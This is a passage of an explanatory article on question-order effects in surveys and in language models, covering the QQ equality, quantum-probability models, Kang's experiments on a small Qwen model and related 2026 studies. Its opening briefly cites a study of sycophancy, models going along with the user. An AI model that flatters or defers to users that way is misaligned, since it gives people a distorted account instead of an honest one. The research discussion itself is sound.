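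Newer models may make such experiments easier to interpret. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with the user, in models including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It found no effect of which letter stood for which verdict. Changing the order of the options between the first turn and a follow-up question detectably changed the answers in only 4 of 60 comparisons, by at most 6.4 points. This result is hard to reconcile with a strong habit of choosing whichever option is in the same position as the previous answer.

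The order of options within a question still affected GPT-5-mini, whose answers to yes-or-no questions shifted 23 points toward the last option. Answers were also still very uniform, with 83% of model-question combinations giving the same verdict in all 33 repetitions. The large letter effects in Kang's experiment may be specific to the small model tested there, but the lack of variation probably isn't.

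### Political even-handedness is a different test

AI developers also use the word "even-handedness" for political balance. A typical test gives the model two mirror-image requests, such as an argument for a left-wing policy and an argument for its right-wing counterpart, and compares the replies. The requests go into separate conversations, so the first reply cannot influence the second.

A model can treat two sides evenly within one conversation yet favour one of them when each is asked about separately. With Kang's undated pair, the model said yes to X 38.7% of the time when X came first, but never said yes to Y when Y came first. Separate conversations would show the same difference, so by that standard the model favoured X. Within a single conversation, it always treated X and Y alike.

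Training a model to be politically balanced may remove the order effect seen in people. If the model already gives two rivals the same answer in separate conversations, there is no difference for the norm of even treatment to correct, just as there was almost none among the Germans, Norwegians and Swedes asked about unions and businesses. Such a model could therefore show no order shift on the reporter questions, which would make it a poor imitation of the Americans who answered them in 1948.

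## Do models obey the regularity found in human order effects?

Question order can change how many people say yes without changing how many give two different answers. In the Clinton–Gore poll, the ratings moved by up to eight points, but the disagreement probability was 0.221 in one order and 0.225 in the other. The QQ equality is the statement that this probability is the same in both orders. (QQ stands for "quantum question", after the theory that predicted it.) For two yes-or-no questions A and B:

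p(A yes, then B no) + p(A no, then B yes) = p(B yes, then A no) + p(B no, then A yes)

The left side minus the right side is the QQ imbalance, q, which can range from −1 to +1. The full table of answers, which Wang and Busemeyer print for people who answered yes or no, shows how it stayed near zero:

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.0% | 56.3% | +7.3 |
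| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 4.5% | 2.6% | −1.9 |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 17.7% | 19.9% | +2.2 |
| No to both | 28.9% | 21.3% | −7.6 |

The two middle rows shifted by nearly the same amount in opposite directions, so their sum hardly changed. Probability theory doesn't require this, because the two columns come from different people.

One poll cannot establish the equality. With about 440 people in each order, chance alone could easily produce an imbalance of 5 points, so a difference of 0.3 points is partly luck.

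### The evidence from human surveys

Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, tested the equality on 72 datasets. According to Inside Science, these were four Gallup polls, 66 Pew surveys from 2001 to 2011 and two laboratory experiments. The national surveys each had between 651 and 3,006 participants.

*Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, by Costello and Watts, reprints the page with the main results. Across the 66 Pew surveys, which nobody had selected for showing an order effect, the order effects were larger than chance would produce (p = 0.0004), but the imbalances were not (p = 0.46).

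Most of those surveys are weak tests of the equality, because it holds automatically when order has no effect. The informative cases are the 17 studies with a large effect, meaning that the changes in "yes to both" and "no to both", or the changes in the two mixed rows, added up to more than 10 points. (The Clinton–Gore total is 15.) In these studies, the imbalance stayed small, and it shrank relative to the order effect as the effect grew.

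The equality has exceptions. In the baseball poll about Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, 34% of people answered the two questions differently when Rose came first, compared with 19% when Jackson did. Wang and Busemeyer argue that the equality does not apply here because the interviewer read out new information between the two questions. According to Costello and Watts, the equality also does not seem to hold when other questions come between the two.

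The abortion experiment of 1979 is probably another exception. Support on the general question fell by 13 points when it came second, while support in the case of a birth defect hardly changed. For the equality to hold, at least 6.5% of the people asked the general question first must have supported abortion for a woman who wants no more children but opposed it for a serious birth defect. Fewer than 20% opposed it for a birth defect, so about a third of them would have had to give this odd pair of answers. The published shares do not rule that out, but it seems unlikely. One of the best-replicated order effects may therefore violate the equality, in which case a model that reproduced the effect accurately would violate it too.

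### Why a quantum model predicts the equality

Quantum probability is a way of calculating probabilities from geometry. Physicists developed it because the order of two measurements can affect their results, but the calculation involves no physics. Wang and Busemeyer represent a person's beliefs as an arrow of length 1. Each question has two axes at right angles, one for yes and one for no, and the axes are tilted differently for each question.

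The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's shadow on that answer's axis. When the person answers, the arrow moves onto the chosen answer's axis, and the next question starts from there. Answering therefore changes the belief, which produces an order effect.

In Wang and Busemeyer's simplest example, the chance of a yes is 70% for Clinton and 96% for Gore when the question about him comes first. The yes axes for the two men are 45 degrees apart, so after any answer about one man, the arrow lies at 45 degrees to both the yes and no axes for the other. The squared length of its shadow on each axis is then 0.5. The chance of a yes is therefore 50% for either man when the question about him comes second, and Gore's lead disappears.

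The disagreement probability in this example is also 50% in both orders. It depends only on the angle between the two sets of axes, which is the same whether Clinton or Gore comes first. The arrow's starting position affects how many people say yes, but not how many answer the two questions differently.

Two dimensions are too few to model the real poll. A two-dimensional model requires people who said yes to the first question to be exactly as likely to give a different second answer as people who said no. In the half of the poll that asked about Clinton first, 8% gave a different second answer after a yes, compared with 38% after a no. Wang and Busemeyer's full model allows any number of dimensions, and they prove that the QQ equality still holds.

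Some matrix algebra shows that the disagreement probability is the same in either order. Let P project the arrow onto the "yes" region for one question, and let Q do the same for the other. Projecting twice gives the same result as projecting once, so PP = P and QQ = Q. When P comes first, the disagreement probability depends on P(1 − Q)P + (1 − P)Q(1 − P), which multiplies out to P + Q − PQ − QP. Exchanging P and Q leaves this expression the same.

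The prediction is impressive because the model has no adjustable number that could have been tuned to fit it. But the prediction is about answers, and the phrase "quantum nature of human judgments" in the 2014 article's title is easy to misread as a claim about the brain itself. Busemeyer and Wang (2015) state that this research is not about whether the brain is a quantum computer. An ordinary computer can do the same geometric calculations, and so could ordinary brain cells.

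The model also has a problem with memory. If an interviewer asks about Clinton, then Gore, then Clinton again, we would expect most people to repeat their first answer. In the 45-degree example, the model predicts that half of them would change it, because the Gore question has moved the arrow. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (2014) argues that the standard model cannot combine order effects with this kind of repetition. In *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* (2017), Busemeyer and Wang put such sequences to 325 people on 12 sets of issues and report support for the model's prediction that the question in between makes the repeated answer less certain.

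### Repeating an answer gives the same result

A much simpler process also satisfies the equality. In it, respondents answer the second question by repeating their first answer with a fixed probability r, and otherwise answer as if the second question had come first. Kang proves that the probability that their two answers differ is the same in both orders.

Suppose that 50% say yes to A and 70% say yes to B when each comes first, and that r is 0.4. With A first, a yes to A followed by a no to B requires a yes (0.5), no repetition (0.6) and a fresh no (0.3), which gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09. The other combinations work the same way:

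| Answers | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Yes to A, no to B | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| No to A, yes to B | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| No to both | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Disagreement probability | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Only the 60% who answer afresh can give two different answers, because the rest repeat their first answer. For that 60%, the two answers are independent, so the order doesn't matter.

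The order still changes the shares. B gets 41% + 21% = 62% when it comes second, down 8 points from 70% when it comes first, while A rises 8 points, from 50% to 58%. B's order shift is r times the difference between A's and B's first-position shares, here 0.4 × (50 − 70) = −8 points, and A's shift is the same size in the other direction. These shares are close to those in the published Clinton–Gore poll.

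So a respondent with no quantum features can pass the test exactly. But fixed repetition cannot explain human order effects in general. It always raises the less popular side and lowers the more popular side by the same amount, so it can't produce the contrast between Gingrich and Dole, or the racial hostility result, in which both shares rose.

Wang and colleagues tested a related model on their human data. It predicted that order effects would be proportional to the difference between the first-position shares. The correlation was 0.04, so they rejected the model.

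*Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* answers their challenge with a wider class of models in which people sometimes repeat a choice. Costello and Watts offer another non-quantum explanation, in which people estimate probabilities with random error and the first question makes some memories easier to recall. They also argue that the quantum model cannot explain other regularities in how people judge probabilities. For example, people's estimates for "A" and "B" have, on average, the same sum as their estimates for "A and B" and "A or B", as probability theory requires. The equality appears to describe many human surveys well, but its cause is still in dispute.

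### When people repeat yes more readily than no

The equality fails if people are more likely to repeat a yes on the second question than a no. It fails, for example, if the shares are still 50% and 70% but people repeat a yes with probability 0.6 and a no with probability 0.2.

With A first, the two kinds of disagreement have probabilities of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06 and 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28, or 0.34 together. With B first, they are 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14 and 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12, or 0.26 together. The imbalance is 0.34 − 0.26 = +0.08. More people start with a yes when the more popular question comes first. A yes is more likely to be repeated than a no, so fewer people give two different answers.

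Kang's general formula for this case multiplies the difference between the two repetition rates by the difference between the two first-position shares: (0.2 − 0.6) × (0.5 − 0.7) = +0.08. The imbalance disappears if the first-position shares are equal, however much the repetition rates differ.

This case matters for the norm of even-handedness because, in the experiments on unions and businesses, permissions seemed to carry over more reliably than refusals, which should produce a small imbalance. The 2013–2015 American shares differed by 6.4 points, so even the lopsided rates above would give an imbalance of only about 0.026 (0.4 × 0.064), too small to detect in most surveys.

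The equality also fails when people repeat their first answer more often after one question than after the other. If people in the example repeat their answer 40% of the time after A but 60% after B, the probability that their two answers disagree is 0.30 when A comes first and 0.20 when B comes first.

### Kang's results

Kang found no earlier test of the QQ equality on a language model with the questions in successive turns. In this test, a pair satisfied the equality if its imbalance was at most 0.02 in either direction. Of the 18 pairs, 5 satisfied it and 13 violated it. In 11 of those 13, the imbalance was at least 0.18, which is very large by human standards.

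The table compares the four pairs that have human results. The middle two columns are for the model without a persona.

| Pair | People | Model, both answer keys averaged | Model, each key | Model as an average American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, Gore | −0.003 | +0.18 | −0.56 and +0.92 | −0.57 |
| Gingrich, Dole | −0.003 | +0.98 | +0.96 and +1.00 | +0.11 |
| White hostility, black hostility | −0.019 | 0.00 | 0.00 and 0.00 | +0.65 |
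| Affirmative action for minorities, for women | +0.043 | +0.01 | 0.00 and +0.01 | 0.00 |

The human figure for affirmative action comes from Wang and Busemeyer's laboratory study and could be due to chance. It would fall outside Kang's limit of 0.02, which suits probabilities read directly from a model but is too strict for a small sample of people.

Three of the model's five passes are very weak evidence that it obeys the equality. For the affirmative-action pair, the 1979 pair and the copy of Gingrich–Dole with different names, the order shifts added up to less than 1 point, so there was no order effect on which to test the equality. The other two passes, on the racial hostility pair and the undated reciprocity pair, came with large shifts, which shows that a language model can satisfy the equality even when question order strongly affects its answers.

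The persona did not help. Six of the eight pairs that Kang repeated with it violated the equality, compared with four of the same eight without it. The racial hostility pair and the 1979 pair both passed without the persona and clearly failed with it.

Whether a pair violated the equality also depended on the answer letters. Of the 13 lettered pairs, 8 violated it with one answer key and 4 with the letters swapped. Four pairs changed result, all from a violation to a pass, because their order effects nearly vanished with the second key, not because those effects became more human-like.

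### Why saturation decides the result

The equality holds approximately in people, but it has almost no chance of doing so when a model is nearly certain of its answers. If a model is certain of both answers, its disagreement probability is 0 or 1 in each order, so the imbalance can only be −1, 0 or +1.

The outcome depends on how many of the two answers change when the order is reversed. If neither changes, the equality holds. If exactly one changes, two matching answers become different or two different answers become the same, and the imbalance is −1 or +1. If both change, for example from two yeses to two noes, the equality still holds.

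A saturated model's verdict is therefore little more than a count of reversed answers.

This also makes a failure hard to interpret. If the 1979 pair is the abortion experiment, its imbalance of −1.00 under the persona could be an exaggerated version of a modest imbalance in people, even though it looks as far from human behaviour as possible.

### Does the imbalance exceed the order shifts?

Kang adds a second test, which comes from a theory called Contextuality-by-Default. It compares the size of the imbalance with the sum of the two order shifts, ignoring their signs:

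|q| ≤ |order shift of A| + |order shift of B|

If the same people answered in both orders and A's share of yes answers differed by 10 points, at least 10% of them must have changed their answer about A. Each changed answer can make a person's answers to A and B disagree where they had agreed, or the reverse. If the shares for A and B shift by 10 and 5 points, changes by at most 15% of people could explain both shifts, and these changes could alter the probability of disagreement by at most 15 points. If that probability changes by more, additional answers must have changed in directions that cancel out in the shares. Researchers call this excess "contextuality".

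An excess can have an ordinary cause, such as Smith's associational effects, which change the correlation between the answers but not the share giving each answer. If two questions each get 50% yes in both orders, but the share saying yes to both rises from 25% in one order to 40% in the other, the probability of disagreement falls from 50% to 20%. Both order shifts are zero, so the imbalance of 0.30 exceeds the limit.

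The same reasoning applies to the 1991 finding on relationships and life satisfaction. If those questions had been yes-or-no, and half of people had said yes to each, the rise in correlation from 0.32 to 0.67 would have cut the disagreement probability from 34% to about 17%, which would violate the equality and exceed the limit. With the later replication's correlations of 0.44 and 0.38, the imbalance would be only 3 points.

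Sixteen of Kang's 18 pairs were within the limit. The other two were too close to the limit to classify because the model gave tiny probabilities to words other than the permitted answers. With the persona, five of eight pairs were within the limit and three were too close to classify.

But this result was almost inevitable for a saturated model, because with a single answer key, a model that is certain of all its answers can never exceed the limit. If exactly one answer changes, the imbalance and the sum of the order shifts are both 1, exactly at the limit. If neither or both change, the imbalance is zero. Many of Kang's violations lie almost exactly on the limit. The Cold War pair, for example, has an imbalance of 0.730 and order shifts that add up to 0.733. The absence of an excess is therefore very weak evidence about how this model handles the earlier question.

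### A pronoun experiment with a different result

Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, report such an excess in many cases, though their task was not a survey. They had five open-weight models fill the blank with "she" or "he" in sentences such as "The technician told the customer BLANK could pay in cash". An earlier sentence used "she" or "he" for the other person, here the technician, which gives no information about the customer's gender.

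It affected the answers all the same, and in most of the models it predicted the chosen pronoun better than gender stereotypes or any other feature the researchers measured. The models tended to repeat the earlier pronoun. Kumar and colleagues then applied a version of the contextuality test to 180 pairs of sentences, to check whether anything remained after allowing for the changes in each pronoun's overall share:

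| Model | Pairs with an excess |
|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 52% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19% |

One plausible reason these results differ from Kang's is that some of these models gave more varied answers. Without an earlier sentence, GPT-OSS chose "she" about half the time on average, so its answers had room to vary, unlike those of Kang's model. The number of pairs with an excess also rose when the researchers raised GPT-OSS's temperature.

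A larger difference is in the calculation. Kang's test uses the probability of each combination of two answers. Kumar and colleagues fixed the earlier pronoun themselves and measured only the later one, so they had no paired answers. Their printed formula instead multiplies two separate averages, each between −1 and 1. When two such numbers change, their product can never change by more than the two changes added together. Taken literally, with the same averages used throughout, the formula could therefore never produce an excess. The percentages in the table must depend on a further step missing from the article's formulas, and they are not comparable with Kang's results until someone clarifies that step.

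The order of the two pronouns in the prompt also mattered. For GPT-OSS, more than a quarter of the pairs showed an excess when "he" came first, but only 3% did when "she" came first. The models also often misunderstood the sentences. When asked which of the two people the missing pronoun referred to, Qwen was right 45% of the time and Llama 58%, about as good as guessing. If a model interprets the missing pronoun as referring to the person in the earlier sentence, repeating that person's pronoun is sensible. The experiment had no human comparison, so it shows that irrelevant context affects these models, but not that it affects them more than it affects people.

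### What a pass or a failure can show

If a model's answers violate the equality, that rules out two explanations of them under the tested prompt: the standard quantum model, and repetition at one fixed rate. It does not rule out every quantum-style model, since some more general versions can violate the equality, as Kang points out. It also does not show what the model did instead, because unequal repetition, a preference for one letter and a single reversed answer can all produce the same imbalance.

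A pass is even weaker evidence, because a model can pass by ignoring the order, by repeating itself at a fixed rate or by reversing both answers. A pass would count as a resemblance to people only if the model's order shifts were also similar to people's in size and direction. None of Kang's passes that can be compared with human results meets that condition, and all of them come from one model with about 4 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems.

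A more informative test would use many different personas, so that the answers vary for the same reason they do in a population. The mix of personas would have to be the same in both orders. Kang shows that the whole group then satisfies the equality if each persona does, whereas different mixes could create an imbalance that no single persona has. With a disagreement probability like the one in the Clinton–Gore poll, counting replies would take about 3,400 runs in each order for a margin of error of 0.02. Each persona's results would matter as much as the total, because two personas with imbalances of +0.5 and −0.5 would cancel out and pass the test together.

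## Why might a model show an order effect, or none?

A single order effect can fit several explanations. When Kang told a small Qwen model to answer as an average American in 1979, swapping two questions, very probably the two on abortion, shifted its answers by a total of 100 points. The model may have learned from human writing to leave out what it has just covered. It may have memorised a famous result. Or it may have put so much probability on a single answer to each question that a small influence completely flipped one of them.

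An order effect could also arise because a model copies its earlier answer or gives a new one consistent with it. Another possible cause is a norm of fairness, which training as an assistant could have strengthened. The table lists what each cause predicts. "Untested" marks predictions that no known experiment has tested on a language model.

| Cause | Direction of the shift | If the first answer were the opposite | If a lead-in announced both questions | If the names changed |
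|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying or consistency | Toward the first answer | Shift reverses | No change (untested) | No change |
| Conversational norms | General answer leaves out the specific topic | Little change in the general answer (untested) | Topic left out more often (untested) | No change (untested) |
| Recall of published results | Same as in the published survey | No change (untested) | No change (untested) | Shift disappears |
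| Fairness norm | Less popular rival gains, more popular one loses | Shift reverses | Smaller shift (untested) | No change if they are still rivals (untested) |
| Very confident answers | None, or a complete flip | No change, or a flip | No change, or a flip (untested) | No change, or a flip |

The lead-in is a useful test because it should weaken a fairness effect but strengthen a part-whole effect. People show a fairness effect only if they don't think of the other side until the second question, and announcing that both unions and businesses are coming up would bring the other side to mind from the start. For part-whole questions, the same kind of announcement strengthened the effect in people in 1991.

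### Copying and consistency

Copying and consistency usually predict the same answer, but *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) used a task in which the consistent answer is a different number from the earlier one. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were told that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and estimated the chance that the man was the doctor. They were then told that one of the two had recently performed surgery, and estimated the chances again.

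The models also estimated what percentage of doctors and what percentage of nurses perform surgery. This question came first in half of the 420 conversations with each model and last in the other half. A second version, with 840 conversations per model, replaced the doctor and nurse with a pilot and a flight attendant, and surgery with talking to air traffic control. The table gives the median final estimate that the person who did the job-related task was the doctor or pilot.

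| Task | Respondents | Percentages asked first | Percentages asked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | People | 84% | 99% |
| | GPT-4o | 95% | 99% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 95% |
| Pilot | People | 90% | 90% |
| | GPT-4o | 100% | 95% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 95% |

Claude seems to have kept its answers consistent with each other in the doctor task. It always estimated that 0% of nurses perform surgery, which implies that whoever operated must be the doctor. When that 0% was already in the conversation, Claude's final estimate was 100% in all 210 cases. When the percentages came last, its estimates were usually a little lower. Copying can't explain this, because copying the earlier answer would have produced an estimate of 0%.

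GPT-4o's results don't fit this explanation as well. It also put the nurses' share at 0% in nearly every conversation, but in the doctor task its final estimates were slightly lower when that figure came first. In the pilot task they were higher. So consistency with earlier text may explain three of the four model results, but not GPT-4o's result in the doctor task.

A model with very uniform answers can show a very large standardised effect even when question order changes those answers only slightly. For GPT-4o in the pilot task, the medians for the two orders were only 5 points apart, but the rank-biserial correlation was 0.99, where 1 would mean that every estimate in one order was higher than every estimate in the other. People's medians in the doctor task were 15 points apart, but the correlation was only 0.33 because their answers were much more spread out.

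### An earlier judgment about the same case

In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (2026), Bessis, Wills and colleagues tested whether giving one judgment changes a later one. They used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage of incriminating evidence and one of exonerating evidence. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 read both passages, in one order or the other, and then rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In about half of the 720 runs per model, the model also rated guilt after the first passage.

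The comparison data came from an earlier experiment in which 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors and defence attorneys, gave 715 final ratings of the same cases.

| Respondents | Earlier rating? | Exonerating evidence last | Incriminating evidence last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| | Yes | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | No | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
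| | Yes | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| | Yes | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

People and both models gave more weight to the evidence they read last, though the effect was much weaker in GPT-5.2 than in people or the other model. This is an effect of evidence order, not question order. Asking for an earlier rating is closer to a survey question-order experiment, because it adds a question before the final one.

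In all three groups, the earlier rating made the difference between the two evidence orders larger. If a model were copying its earlier rating, the difference would shrink. A rating given after only the exonerating evidence should be low, so a model that stuck to it would give a lower final rating when the incriminating evidence followed. Instead, GPT-4o's final rating rose by 1.27 points and GPT-5.2's by 0.33.

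Bessis and colleagues suggest that the models may have anchored on their earlier output, giving a later rating closer to the earlier one. That could explain why GPT-4o's final rating rose by 0.70 points when the exonerating evidence came last, since its earlier rating would have been high. It doesn't explain the larger rise in the other order. Bessis and colleagues propose replacing the earlier rating with a question unrelated to guilt, to test whether any extra turn in the conversation has the same effect.

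The resemblance to people is also only partial. Giving an earlier rating lowered people's final ratings when the exonerating evidence came last and raised them when the incriminating evidence came last. It raised GPT-4o's final ratings in both cases.

These findings and the Qwen results, in which a yes often led to a no, make simple copying unlikely as a general explanation. Copying may still matter under some prompts, such as the helpful-assistant prompt that Armstrong used.

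### Conversational norms

An earlier question can change what a later one seems to mean. Claude's first estimate in the hospital task may be an example. Its median estimate of the chance that the man was the doctor was 50% when the conversation began with that estimate, and 71% when the conversation began with the percentages of doctors and nurses who perform surgery.

Consistency can't easily explain this change. The percentages concerned people of one sex, such as male doctors and male nurses, and the share of male doctors who operate has no bearing on how likely the man is to be a doctor. But a request for workforce statistics may make the next question seem statistical too, when 50% would otherwise seem the fair answer. Vitali and Banaji did not test this interpretation, and GPT-4o's first estimate hardly changed in the same task.

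Part-whole questions would provide the best evidence for conversational norms. The effects Saynova and colleagues found are in the direction we would expect if models leave the relationship out of the general rating, but their experiments lacked the lead-in needed to confirm this.

### Recall of published results

Kang checked for memorisation by comparing three question pairs with renamed copies, such as one that replaced Clinton and Gore with Blair and Brown. Kang decided in advance to suspect memorisation if the total order shift differed by more than 30 points between original and copy in at least two of the three pairs.

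Only one pair passed that limit. The table gives the totals in points, with the original first and the copy second.

| Pair | Both answer keys averaged | First key | Letters swapped | As an average American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton and Gore | 74, 80 | 56, 156 | 92, 5 | 57, 100 |
| Gingrich and Dole | 98, 0 | 96, 0 | 100, 0 | 11, 47 |
| Approve or disapprove | 31, 60 | 62, 22 | 0, 98 | Not run |

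The "one of three" result was close. The approve–disapprove pair differed by just under 29 points, and a slightly larger difference would have raised the alarm. With either answer key alone, all three pairs differed by more than 30 points. Averaging the two keys hid most of this because, in two of the pairs, the original shifted more with one key and the copy shifted more with the other.

Even so, the differences don't look like memorisation. If the model were recalling published results, the effect should be larger with the original names, but the copy had the larger total in two of the three averaged comparisons and in both comparisons with the persona. The exception was Gingrich–Dole without a persona, where the model's answers did not resemble the published result.

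The simplest explanation is that the model's answers were unstable, and that changing the names affected them much as swapping the letters did. Three pairs are too few to be sure. New names also bring new associations, as Kang points out, and an average American in 1997 may have had no opinion of Gordon Brown. The three pairs don't include the abortion experiment or any test of even-handedness, so recall could still explain those results.

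A model may not reproduce even a well-known effect. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Itamar Gati found that people rate two countries as more similar when the less prominent one comes first, as when they compare North Korea to China. Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with eight models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama. They varied the temperature and the wording, which gave 96 combinations.

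The paper looks for combinations with a significant effect in the human direction that disappeared when a single prompt contained both orders. It counts nine in its text but lists eight. Chance would produce about five significant results in 96 tests, so this is weak evidence of a human-like effect. With the original wording, GPT-4 met both criteria at only one of four temperatures. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, and it varied the order of countries within a question, not the order of questions.

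### Fairness norms and training

If training as an assistant strengthens a norm of fairness, the instruction-tuned version of a model should show a larger even-handedness effect than its base version. Kang tested only an instruction-tuned model, so the role of this training is still unknown.

Vitali and Banaji provide related evidence on how strongly models apply a norm of equal treatment. In one of their pilot studies, models read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, then chose whether the man was more likely, less likely or equally likely to be a doctor. GPT-4o and Claude chose "equally likely" in every run, compared with 93% of people. The models then rated a person's statement that the man was more likely, scoring how fair, just, accurate and intelligent it was on scales from 1 to 7. Claude gave the statement the lowest rating on all four scales in 99.5% of runs.

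Claude applied the norm less uniformly to other jobs. It said the man was more likely to be a firefighter in 61% of runs, but it never said he was more likely to be a butcher. These judgments also concern equality between the sexes, which is different from giving one rival what the other has just received.

Stronger fairness training could increase the order effect if the fairness norm influences only the second answer, or remove it if the norm influences the first answer as well.

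### Very confident answers

A lack of variation can hide an order effect. Vitali and Banaji varied whether the man or the woman came first in the scenario, and had people, GPT-4o and Claude rate the person who made the statement about doctors. The order made no significant difference to the ratings in any of the three groups. But nearly all of Claude's ratings were at the bottom of the scale, so a change in order could not have lowered them.

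When the job was butcher, firefighter or construction worker instead of doctor, both models' ratings depended significantly on whether the man or the woman came first, and the size of the effect varied by job. People's ratings still showed no significant effect. The lack of an effect in the doctor scenario is therefore poor evidence that the models are unaffected by this kind of order.

Very confident answers have several possible causes. Kang points to research suggesting that training on human preferences makes a model's output less diverse and its probabilities less accurate as measures of uncertainty. Base models are often better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that the answers they give a 70% probability are right closer to 70% of the time. A model may also give more probability to the letter A or B regardless of which answer it stands for. And it may have a strong leaning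 on some questions, which would appear in any format.

The calculation can also exaggerate confidence. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 4% and "No" 1%, dividing each by their total gives 80% and 20%, which widens the gap from 3 percentage points to 60. This hardly affected Kang's results, because words other than the permitted answers never had a combined probability above about 2 in 10 million. Kang recommends separating the remaining causes with experiments that vary the stage of training, the answer labels and the way of calculating the shares.

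More uniform answers might also partly explain why GPT-5.2 responded less to evidence order than GPT-4o did. The published test statistics imply that, leaving aside the effects of the experimental conditions, differences between the six cases account for about 93% of the variation in GPT-5.2's ratings and 81% in GPT-4o's. GPT-5.2 may weigh evidence more evenly, or it may give a case nearly the same rating whatever the order of the evidence. Its order effect was still statistically significant, so uniform answers do not always eliminate the effect.

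### Does more careful reasoning help?

Bessis and colleagues also tried three other prompts on both models, telling the model to act as an impartial legal expert, to take its time and reason carefully, or to be ready to justify its rating. None removed the effect of evidence order.

The prompt to reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's difference between the two orders from about 1.5 points to 1.2, averaged over runs with and without an earlier rating. It had no significant effect on GPT-5.2's difference, but the prompt about justification raised that difference from about 0.4 to 0.8.

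The models had to reply with a number and no other text, so these prompts do not test extended reasoning. Bessis and colleagues left out chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, because the written steps could act as another intermediate judgment.

The same problem would affect a question-order experiment. Reasoning could help a model notice that an earlier question is irrelevant, or the model could use it to argue for matching its earlier answer, as DeepSeek-R1 sometimes did in the personality tests by Sandhan and colleagues. A useful experiment would fix the first answer, vary how much the model reasons before the second, and include an unrelated first question for comparison. If reasoning reduced the effect of the related question but not the unrelated one, the model would be doing more than ignoring earlier text.

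## What do matches and mismatches mean for simulated surveys?

If a language model could predict exactly what Americans in 1997 would say about Bill Clinton and Al Gore, with each question in a new conversation, it would put Clinton at 50% and Gore at 68%, the shares Gallup found when each man came first. Those figures would be right as estimates of what people thought of each man on his own. But the 18-point gap between them would be wrong as a forecast of an ordinary poll, because a pollster who asked the same people both questions would have found a gap of 10 or 11 points.

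### Should a simulated survey contain order effects?

The simplest argument for reproducing order effects is that real surveys contain them. Researchers also want to test questionnaires before they pay for interviews. A polling organisation might want to know whether its question about birth defects will lower support for abortion in the next question, and a simulator without order effects could not show this. Another argument is that order effects can be part of how people understand a questionnaire. If people take a general question to be about everything they have not yet mentioned, a simulator that ignores the earlier question is in effect answering a different question from the one people answer.

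Pollsters mostly treat order effects as a nuisance, and many randomise the order of their questions to spread the effects evenly. With a model, they can avoid the effects by asking each question in a new conversation. People remember earlier questions, so a pollster who wanted each of 30 questions to be answered first would need 30 separate samples.

Many researchers who simulate surveys reset the model during the questionnaire. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, reviewed 75 preprints and found that 66 used "slow" sampling, which gives the model a small part of the questionnaire at a time and resets it after each part. Seventeen used "fast" sampling, which puts the whole questionnaire into one prompt (eight used both). Few explain the choice. Lam and colleagues infer that researchers are following precedent, working around models' trouble with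 long prompts, or trying to avoid question-order effects.

Lam and colleagues conclude that the worry about question order is overstated for current models. They point out that fast sampling is closer to how people answer surveys, and they do not themselves argue that avoiding order effects is an advantage. To compare the two methods, they had GPT-5.4 answer 27 questions on immigration and ethics as each of 2,012 Singaporeans who had taken the World Values Survey, 30 times per person with each method.

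| Compared with the human answers | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in a question's mean, in standard deviations | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Share of the human standard deviation retained | 24% | 23% |
| Agreement on which immigration answers go together | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Agreement on which ethics answers go together | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The last two rows are correlations, and a random resample of the human data scored above 0.99 on both. Overall, fast sampling did at least as well as slow sampling and cost half as much.

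This is good evidence that putting the questions together does not make a simulation less accurate on average, but weak evidence about question order, which the study never varied. The slow version also kept all eight immigration questions in one prompt, so order effects within that block could occur with both methods.

Some answers did depend on what else was in the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 is the most favourable view of immigration's effect on crime, the average was 1.51 with slow sampling, 1.08 with fast sampling and 1.04 among people. On whether suicide is justifiable, rated from 1 to 10, the average fell from 1.77 with slow sampling to 1.42 with fast sampling, further from the human average of 2.42. A researcher interested in a single question can't rely on such changes averaging out.

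### Is a new conversation neutral?

People don't necessarily answer a question more accurately when it comes first. In the 1979 experiment, 61% supported abortion for a woman who wants no more children when that question came first, and 48% did when it followed the birth-defect question. If some of the 61% were thinking of birth defects, the 48% may be the better measure of support for abortion for the stated reason. Starting a new conversation for each question ensures that the model always gets it first, but the resulting figure isn't necessarily the better measure of public opinion.

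Researchers sometimes build a simulated respondent's persona from a real person's earlier survey answers. The order of the questions in that survey may have influenced those answers, and starting a new conversation with the model would not remove that influence.

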